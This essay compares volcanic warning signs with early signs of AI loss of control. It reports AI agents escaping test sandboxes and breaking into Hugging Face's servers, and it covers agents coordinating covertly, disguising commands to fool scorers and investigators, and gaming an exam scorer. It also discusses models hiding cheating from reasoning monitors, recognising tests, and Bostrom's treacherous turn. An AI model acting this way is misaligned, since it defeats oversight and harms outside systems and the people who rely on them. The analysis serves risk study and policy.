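Research on other hazards suggests that an explanation can limit the harm false alarms do to later responses. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads using advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made little difference to whether they followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that a needless evacuation before one hurricane in 1996 had little effect on whether residents of the Carolinas evacuated before the next one a few weeks later.

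False alarms cause more trouble when acting on them is expensive and nobody explains what went wrong. Some households that stayed home during Cyclone Sidr blamed their decision on an earlier false tsunami warning. At Pinatubo, scientists believed they had lost some trust because of the prolonged alert in 1992.

A false alarm can also serve as practice. Volcanic unrest at Rabaul, in Papua New Guinea, cost more than $22 million between 1983 and 1985 without producing an eruption, according to Phillipson and colleagues. During those years, officials drew up evacuation plans and residents learned the routes. When strong earthquakes began in September 1994, most people left the town within about a day, many without waiting for an order. The eruption that followed killed only a few people.

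### Who gets credit for a disaster that did not happen?

Leaders have to justify the cost of a needless evacuation, and they may have nothing to show for preventing a disaster. Successful prevention can even look like a mistake, as when people decided that the Y2K bug had been a hoax. If voters reward only the help they can see, politicians have a reason to wait and respond to a disaster instead of preventing it.

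In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested this in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending in the previous three years on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. Their model compared each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between counties could not produce the result. It also controlled for national swings and disaster damage.

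Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a four-year election cycle. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

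They suggest several reasons for the difference. A relief payment arrives soon after a disaster and goes to a particular person, while a flood wall protects everyone and may not prevent a flood until after the president has left office. Voters also cannot see how bad the flood would have been without the wall.

A simpler possibility is that few voters knew about the preparedness money. It came to less than a dollar per American per year, so the study does not show how voters would respond to a large, well-publicised programme.

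Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) make a related criticism in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not what people wanted, and voters might value prevention without knowing which politicians had funded it. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% said the reverse. Prevention remained more popular after respondents had read arguments for both sides.

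People can easily say they support prevention, and the respondents were not a random sample of Americans. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. That is better evidence because voters made real decisions, although they were voting on a named proposal and did not have to notice a politician's past spending.

The two sets of findings are compatible because people may support prevention when asked about it but not reward it at elections if they never hear that it happened. State legislators seem to mistake this for indifference. They tend to think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, so they may be passing up a policy that voters would reward if they knew about it.

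## Will dangerous AI give escalating warning signs, as volcanoes often do?

Volcanologists can estimate how often unrest ends in an eruption because they have watched many volcanoes. Nobody can make a similar estimate for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, because none has happened. The catastrophe that AI safety researchers discuss most is a loss of control. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel described this in September 2026 as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Waiting for warning signs before taking expensive precautions might be reasonable if smaller, steadily worsening failures would come first, but it would be a mistake if the first clear sign would be the catastrophe itself.

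Volcanic unrest is useful for four reasons, and AI has only a partial equivalent for each.

| Why volcanic unrest is useful | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists can measure it, for example in tonnes of gas a day | Capability scores, and the share of test runs in which a system breaks its rules | Tests become too easy, and rule-breaking is easy to miss |
| It has a known cause, since rising magma releases gas | More capable systems can do more damage, and training can reward cheating | Capability does not show what a system will do |
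| Scientists have records of past eruptions | Smaller incidents | Nobody knows which signs would come before a catastrophe |
| It often leaves time to act | Weeks or months, in the best-documented incident | A later incident could develop faster or stay hidden |

### Measuring capability

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching just under an hour by early 2025. At that pace, it would grow from one hour to 16 hours in 28 months.

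METR's tasks stopped being hard enough well before then. In May 2026 it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Similarly, when an earthquake is too strong for a seismograph, the needle hits the edge of the paper, and the record shows that the shaking was severe but not how severe.

Even if people could measure an AI system's capability perfectly, they would also need to know how likely it is to misbehave. A system that could break into a bank might never do so unless someone told it to. At a volcano, capability would correspond to the amount of magma underground, and misbehaviour to its movement. Since no AI catastrophe has happened, nobody knows what time horizon would make one possible.

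### Why smaller failures might come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, people will probably already be using one that is slightly worse. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so it would be hard to miss. The weaker systems would also have time to fail in smaller ways.

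Gradual progress in Christiano's sense, where world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, could still be too fast for governments. Taiwan's 2007 disease-control law came about four years after its SARS outbreak.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations take decades to adopt powerful technologies, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A company would want a system to work reliably on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, so a system that followed instructions in absurdly literal ways would fail while the stakes were low. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and deployment.

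### Why a dangerous system might behave well

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the main objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). If a system has aims its developers would reject, and can work out that they would shut it down or retrain it if they knew, its best strategy is to cooperate until it is too strong to stop. Bostrom calls the change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Until then, the developers would be reassured to see that smarter systems behaved better.

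Gas emissions from Pinatubo dropped before it erupted. In a partial parallel, a fall in observed AI misbehaviour could mean that systems have become safer or that they have become better at hiding it.

This strategy works only if a system can tell when people are testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This ability makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not show that a model would behave differently when tested.

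One reply to Bostrom is that if AI systems become capable gradually, some will try to deceive people before they are good at it, and developers will catch them. But developers then train their systems not to do whatever they caught, which may leave the deception they missed. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI researchers penalised one for writing about cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Clumsy deception may therefore provide a warning, but perhaps only for a short time.

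### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Even if signs appear, people may disagree about what they mean. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would settle whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI usually means an AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of mental work.

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three. If students in groups had been as likely to report it as those who were alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky concludes that people feared looking foolish more than they doubted the fire. He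 argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone knows that leaving is socially acceptable.

Yudkowsky expects AI to give only ambiguous warning signs. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Critics can explain away almost any achievement in this way. He also doubts that experts would know when AGI was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky admits that other people who said "fifty years" turned out to be right, but he argues that nobody could tell the two situations apart at the time.

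Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replies in *Beyond fire alarms* that people rarely depend on such an alarm, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm also rang. People became concerned about the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any single moment when worry became acceptable. Evidence built up, discussion spread, and some people risked embarrassment by speaking early. Grace accepts that fear of looking foolish makes groups less cautious, and that this gradual process is not obviously adequate for AI.

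A reader of her essay objected that the world's response to COVID-19 shows how badly the process can work. Taiwan's response supports both her and the reader. Its officials acted on the first day, without waiting for the rest of the world to agree, so an alarm was not necessary. But many other governments waited, even though they could read the same announcement from Wuhan.

Grace also suggests that people could build alarms. The alert levels at Pinatubo resembled such an alarm, because they gave officials an agreed reason to act while the eruption was still uncertain.

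### Two months of signs before the Hugging Face attack

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a cybersecurity exam, mostly using an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the main events.

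| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents on a shared internal system |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without authorisation |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the shared system |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage |
| 8 July | Staff had rebuilt the system, but agents regained internet access and resumed contact |
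| 10–13 July | Agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into its servers |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert led staff to investigate |

The signs escalated for 60 days between the first note and the break-in on 11 July, almost as long as the ten weeks of unrest at Pinatubo. A team at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and cybersecurity tests resumed once staff had rebuilt the system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Someone had detected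 the signals in time, so the warning chain failed at interpretation.

OpenAI later found a warning sign closer to a volcanologist's gas readings. It searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that, as training went on, agents more often probed off-limits parts of the system and more often passed messages to one another without permission. Training then rewarded some of the probing, which is a plausible cause of what happened in July. Anyone plotting the rates of these two behaviours in June could have seen them rise.

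That is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI used what it had learned from the attack to improve its monitoring for this search, so a monitor built in May might have missed much of the misbehaviour. Nobody has published how often similar notes and outages lead to nothing. Without that number, we can't tell whether the signs in May justified stopping the tests or only a closer look.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June therefore rests on OpenAI's own report.

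### How serious was the attack?

The mildest explanation is that the agents were trying to pass an exam. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks drove the behaviour. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the exam's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)). If the same pattern holds elsewhere, developers could treat prolonged failure on impossible tasks as a warning sign and end those runs early.

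This explanation fits the investigators' findings less well. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole exam within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the effort gained them nothing because its scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

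Cotra adds in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents gave up their own attempts at the exam to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined, an agent disguised a command by appearing to run one while running another. The agents did this to fool the automatic scorer, but it could also fool a human investigator.

Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent editing the tests its own code had to pass. Cotra judges that the July attack was more than halfway from those cases to an AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She is not sure people will get another warning this clear, because later agents might be better at hiding what they do.

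The increase in scale and coordination is well documented, but "more than halfway" is a personal judgement, since nobody knows the full distance. Her forecast will also be hard to check. If nobody finds a hidden operation by early 2027, there could be none, or it could be well hidden.

Some people at OpenAI see the attack as a one-off because the tests were unusual, the model was unreleased and controls have improved since July, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a security company's manager, also emphasises weaknesses in the test environments rather than in the AI alone. On this view, better containment would prevent most of the trouble. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside researchers doubt security controls alone will be enough as agents improve. OpenAI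 itself blamed a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) as much as a failure of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The attack gives Christiano some support, because smaller failures came before a larger one and the agents made little effort to hide from people. It fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on people granting AI systems important powers slowly, because nobody granted these agents access to Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security practice would have prevented the break-in, and that the damage was limited.

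Yudkowsky's prediction about disagreement has also held up fairly well. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", meaning an alarming incident short of catastrophe that could prompt a response, and several AI executives called for slower development. That is closer to a fire alarm than anything before it. Yet well-informed people still disagree about whether the attack was a fault in one company's test or came close to disaster.

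### Incidents at other organisations

Similar behaviour by other companies' models suggests that the July attack did not result only from OpenAI's mistakes. Hindustan Times describes a December 2025 case in which researchers working with ROME, an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reported unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during security tests. In one, a model deleted records belonging to a business whose name resembled that of its fictional target.

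Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of dangerous tendencies than they first appear. Its staff had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and TechRadar reports that in some of the year's incidents the models had been told they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company after being told this may be doing what its testers asked. These models may have mistaken the real world for a test, which is a different problem from the one Bostrom worried about, in which systems recognise a test and behave well.

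The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed more cases on 5 August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in which an agent invented identities to plant malicious software. Hindustan Times reports that the institute recorded 19 attempts to manipulate people, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. These counts are a fair basis for ranking the two models only if the institute ran both about equally often.

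An October incident offers more direct evidence on whether agents can recognise tests. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an article on the Russian site andreyex.ru relaying a BleepingComputer report, says that a company called Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised it as a copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The instructions encouraged this behaviour, but the case suggests that impossible tasks can produce it outside OpenAI too.

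In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training meant to protect the model from malicious instructions may have caused this. If so, a safety measure produced a new kind of misbehaviour, and a monitor that checked only for known kinds could have missed it.

### More danger, or more counting?

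Published counts of AI incidents range from dozens to tens of thousands. METR had documented 44 cases at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California alleges in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 16 November that the company internally acknowledged at least 80, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the state's claims. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of these are not known to have harmed anyone.

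A rising count can have several causes:

reported incidents = runs × misbehaviour rate × share noticed × share disclosed

Reports of AI misbehavior can rise even when agents misbehave no more often than before. Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of runs, and developers disclose every case they notice. With a million runs and a quarter of the cases noticed, they report 2,500 incidents. If the number of runs doubles and developers notice half of the cases, they report 10,000, four times as many. The same problem arose with the growing number of anomalies reported before the Haicheng earthquake.

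The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. That was only 8% above an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March, with a lull between the two. If people's use of agents grew by more than 8% in that time, reported incidents per use fell. The August window also included the publicity about Hugging Face, which probably made people more likely to report other cases.

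Publicity after the attack also encouraged false reports. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary told Fox News that a technology industry contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

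Rates from a fixed test are more informative than counts. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but if Anthropic gave every new model the same test, a rise from 1.5% to 5% would suggest that newer models were more prone to attempt escape. The rates from OpenAI's training run can also be compared over time. Its researchers searched the whole run afterward, so closer attention late in the run cannot explain the rise.

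Severity should be measured separately from the number of incidents, since one attack by 700 agents matters more than a thousand failed attempts to open a forbidden file. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the July attack was still the worst the company had seen, so severity had jumped once by then rather than climbing steadily. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that month that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. His forecast includes an expected severity and a timeframe, which a count of incidents does not.

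### How much should one incident change your mind?

Bayes' rule shows how to update a probability after new evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that developers will lose control of an AI system within ten years, with catastrophic results. Then an incident happens that you consider three times as likely if this danger is real as if it is not.

Imagine 100 possible worlds, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. If such an incident happens in 90% of the dangerous worlds and 30% of the safe ones, it happens in 9 dangerous worlds and 27 safe ones. Of the 36 worlds with an incident, 9 are dangerous, so the probability is now 25%. The same calculation in odds is shorter:

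odds after = odds before × ratio = (1 / 9) × 3 = 3 / 9, which is a probability of 25%

A year without an incident should also count as evidence. That would happen in 1 of the dangerous worlds and 63 of the safe ones, so the probability would fall to 1.6%. But this drop depends on dangerous systems usually revealing themselves through incidents. If they hide so well that incidents are equally common in both kinds of world, the probability stays at 10% after a quiet year.

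Most of the disagreement about the Hugging Face attack comes down to the ratio. All the rows below start from 10%.

| Ratio | Probability afterwards | Why someone might choose this ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | A truly dangerous system would have stayed hidden |
| 1 | 10% | Careless testing would have caused the attack either way |
| 1.5 | 14% | Careless testing was the main cause, but the agents' persistence matters too |
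| 3 | 25% | Agents that are easy to control would seldom go this far |
| 10 | 53% | Such agents would almost never cooperate on this scale or disguise their commands |

No experiment can measure this ratio directly, because we have only one world and don't yet know which kind it is, but some evidence can narrow it. If agents stop attacking outside systems when they have a simple way to abandon impossible tasks, a ratio near 1 would be favoured. If they keep attacking when security is good and the tasks are solvable, a higher ratio would be more reasonable.

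Multiplying the odds by three for every incident would also be wrong, because it assumes the incidents are independent. Two independent incidents, each with a ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 10% to 50%, and three would raise it to 75%. But Anthropic's four incidents shared a cause, the mistaken internet connections, so the later three added much less evidence than the first. Treating all 44 of METR's cases as independent would make catastrophe practically certain, which is absurd.

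People who disagree about the ratio may still agree about what to do. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution that costs 2% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at every probability in the table. One that costs 20% is worth taking only if the ratio is 3 or 10, so the disagreement matters for expensive precautions.

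## Could anyone act in time on a warning about AI?

AI companies can stop their own work quickly, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. But no American regulator had clear authority to order such a halt, and nobody could have stopped all the leading developers at once. A long halt across the industry would also cause significant losses, though a short pause at one company may not.

### Who can order a halt?

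At Pinatubo, scientists judged the danger and elected officials decided how to respond. An AI company does both jobs itself, which can make its response very fast. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced after the Hugging Face attack. Automatic detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

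OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. At Armero, the committee kept discussing until it was too late for people to walk uphill. Under OpenAI's rule, a discussion that goes on too long leads to a pause, but the rule covers only OpenAI's own work.

Public bodies have more limited powers, and most of them concern products that are already on sale.

| Who | What they can do | Can they stop training? |
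|---|---|---|
| A company's managers and board | Pause training or withhold a model | Yes, but only their own |
| European Commission, since August 2026 | Fine a developer, or require it to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | Not expressly |
| California, since January 2026 | Require safety plans and incident reports, and seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Require safety plans and faster incident reports, and seek fines | No |
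| White House accord, since September 2026 | Commits six companies to audits and board review | No |

The Commission has the strongest of these public powers, because it can keep a dangerous model away from European customers. However, the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was not on any market. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, but the break-in at Hugging Face took about three days.

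Six companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They were Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: checks on models during training and use, an internal team to make sure those checks work, outside auditors, and a board committee to enforce repairs. The committee comes closest to an owner in the sense used here, because it would have a known duty to act on bad news. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

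Trump then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that nothing released so far gives the group a role in enforcing the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, but for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Such an investigation takes far longer than an attack.

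Congress could make it clearer who is responsible for acting on a warning about AI. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that regulators be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside a company (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump could still veto a bill. Meanwhile, a lawsuit seeks to stop AI development at five companies, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

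### Company thresholds and volcano alert levels

Several developers publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. These resemble the alert levels at Pinatubo but differ in who controls them.

| | Pinatubo's alert levels | A company's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level | The director of a public institute | The company that built the model |
| What it describes | Signs that an eruption is approaching | What a model is able to do |
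| What follows | Officials and commanders carry out their own plans | The company adds safeguards, or pauses |
| Who can change the rule | The institute | The company |

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework's 2025 version had called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused but continued those that met its new security requirements. It therefore kept its promise only if those requirements were adequate, which OpenAI itself judged. On 18 August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

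An organization can have good reasons to change its warning scale. PHIVOLCS, the Philippine institute, redefined its top levels in 1992 because the old ones had alarmed people needlessly, and OpenAI said its changes would extend safeguards to more of the training process. But an AI company can lose sales by admitting that its model is dangerous, so unlike PHIVOLCS, it has a financial reason to set a lower level.

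Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 revision dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But the change also made the decision to stop depend on Anthropic's competitive position as well as on the danger.

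Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping the promise, so it could still be cautious. But the revision made it harder for outsiders to predict a pause or hold the company to one. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can submit one document for the law and use another "for real". As evidence, he cites Anthropic's decision to write one safety framework to comply with California's law and keep its scaling policy alongside it.

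### Do the 2026 incidents count as a precedent?

People at OpenAI clearly do act on warnings about AI. In late May, staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, but testing continued. In September, the company stopped training its most capable models after one research model gained limited internet access. By then, the Hugging Face attack had taught OpenAI what such access could lead to.

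The attack has had less effect on governments. The United States has so far responded only with voluntary rules, much as Bangladesh took the cheaper measures first after the 1970 cyclone.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from incidents. Amodei (2026) observes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people can easily dismiss the July attack because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, much as they can dismiss the danger after a mild hurricane.

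### Szilard and Asilomar

People have sometimes acted against a technological danger before it harmed anyone. Katja Grace examined one example in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a case study meant to inform work on AI risk. Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knowingly split a uranium atom. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

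After other scientists discovered fission, Szilard asked physicists in America and France to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939, and Szilard's colleagues in New York then published too. In 1940, physicists began withholding results more widely, including the finding that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German scientists decided against graphite and relied on scarce heavy water, but historians disagree about how much American secrecy contributed to that choice.

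Szilard's efforts show that people can act early without a precedent, but also how easily voluntary restraint can collapse when one group refuses to join. Keeping quiet was a small sacrifice compared with giving up the research, yet he could not get everyone to agree until war had begun in Europe. Fear of a German bomb also led Szilard to help persuade President Roosevelt to support uranium research, which grew into the American bomb programme. A warning about a dangerous technology can therefore speed up its development if the people who hear it worry most about a rival developing it first.

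Biologists had more success with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the next year.

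The moratorium worked partly because it was narrow and lasted only about seven months before the conference replaced it. Biologists could continue most of their research, and few companies had money at stake. Afterwards, the Institutes could enforce the guidelines on the laboratories they funded. None of this is true of AI in 2026, when developers are competing for customers and no single funder can discipline them.

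The feared microbes never appeared, and regulators later relaxed the rules. As with Y2K, we can't tell from this whether the precautions prevented a disaster or there was little to prevent. But Asilomar shows that scientists in a field can stop some of their work because of a theoretical danger, when they lose little by stopping and have a plan for starting again.

### What did developers pause in 2026?

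Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The table does not include products that companies withheld.

| Developer and date | What stopped, and for how long | Trigger | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Smaller training runs continued; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
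| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations; also its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had reached real systems during tests | It kept releasing new models |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pre-training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | No incident; the company had raised its safety standards | Pre-training is due to begin in January |

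In August, OpenAI continued other research and kept providing its products to customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays". Its monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

News reports disagree about what prompted the September pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to agents that had overstepped their instructions on US government websites, because OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing those incidents on Friday. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error that let a research model reach the internet. The second explanation fits the dates better. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI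 Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, five days before the Friday disclosure.

OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. Separately, METR and Redwood Research reported finding a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI therefore decided for itself both when to stop training and when it was safe to restart.

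The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though it had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models earlier that month. The company says that no incident or suspected incident prompted this delay, unlike the others. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

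### How much did the pauses cost?

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, and a two-week pause about 15%. Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, so six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. The loss would be smaller if a company could make up some of the time later, for instance because better security prevented another interruption.

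Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading proves little, especially after a volatile first week, but it does not support the idea that investors always react badly to a pause.

Scripps News reports that Amodei described "costly delays". Neither company has published what its pauses cost, so outsiders cannot yet compare that cost with the harm the pauses might have prevented.

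### A payoff table for two firms

A company may be willing to pause for two weeks but not for six months, even if the longer pause would do far more good. Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The figures below are invented and measure how much better or worse off each firm is than if neither had paused.

A two-week pause costs a firm $1 billion in delayed sales, plus $2 billion in business lost to its rival if the rival continues. But the firm finds a fault that would have cost it $5 billion. A six-month pause costs $20 billion in delayed sales, plus $40 billion if the rival continues. It also makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth $30 billion to each firm, even one that did not pause.

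| Firm A | Firm B | Two-week pause: gain to A, gain to B ($ billion) | Six-month pause: gain to A, gain to B ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | +4, +4 | +40, +40 |
| Pauses | Continues | +2, +2 | −30, +70 |
| Continues | Pauses | +2, +2 | +70, −30 |
| Continues | Continues | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

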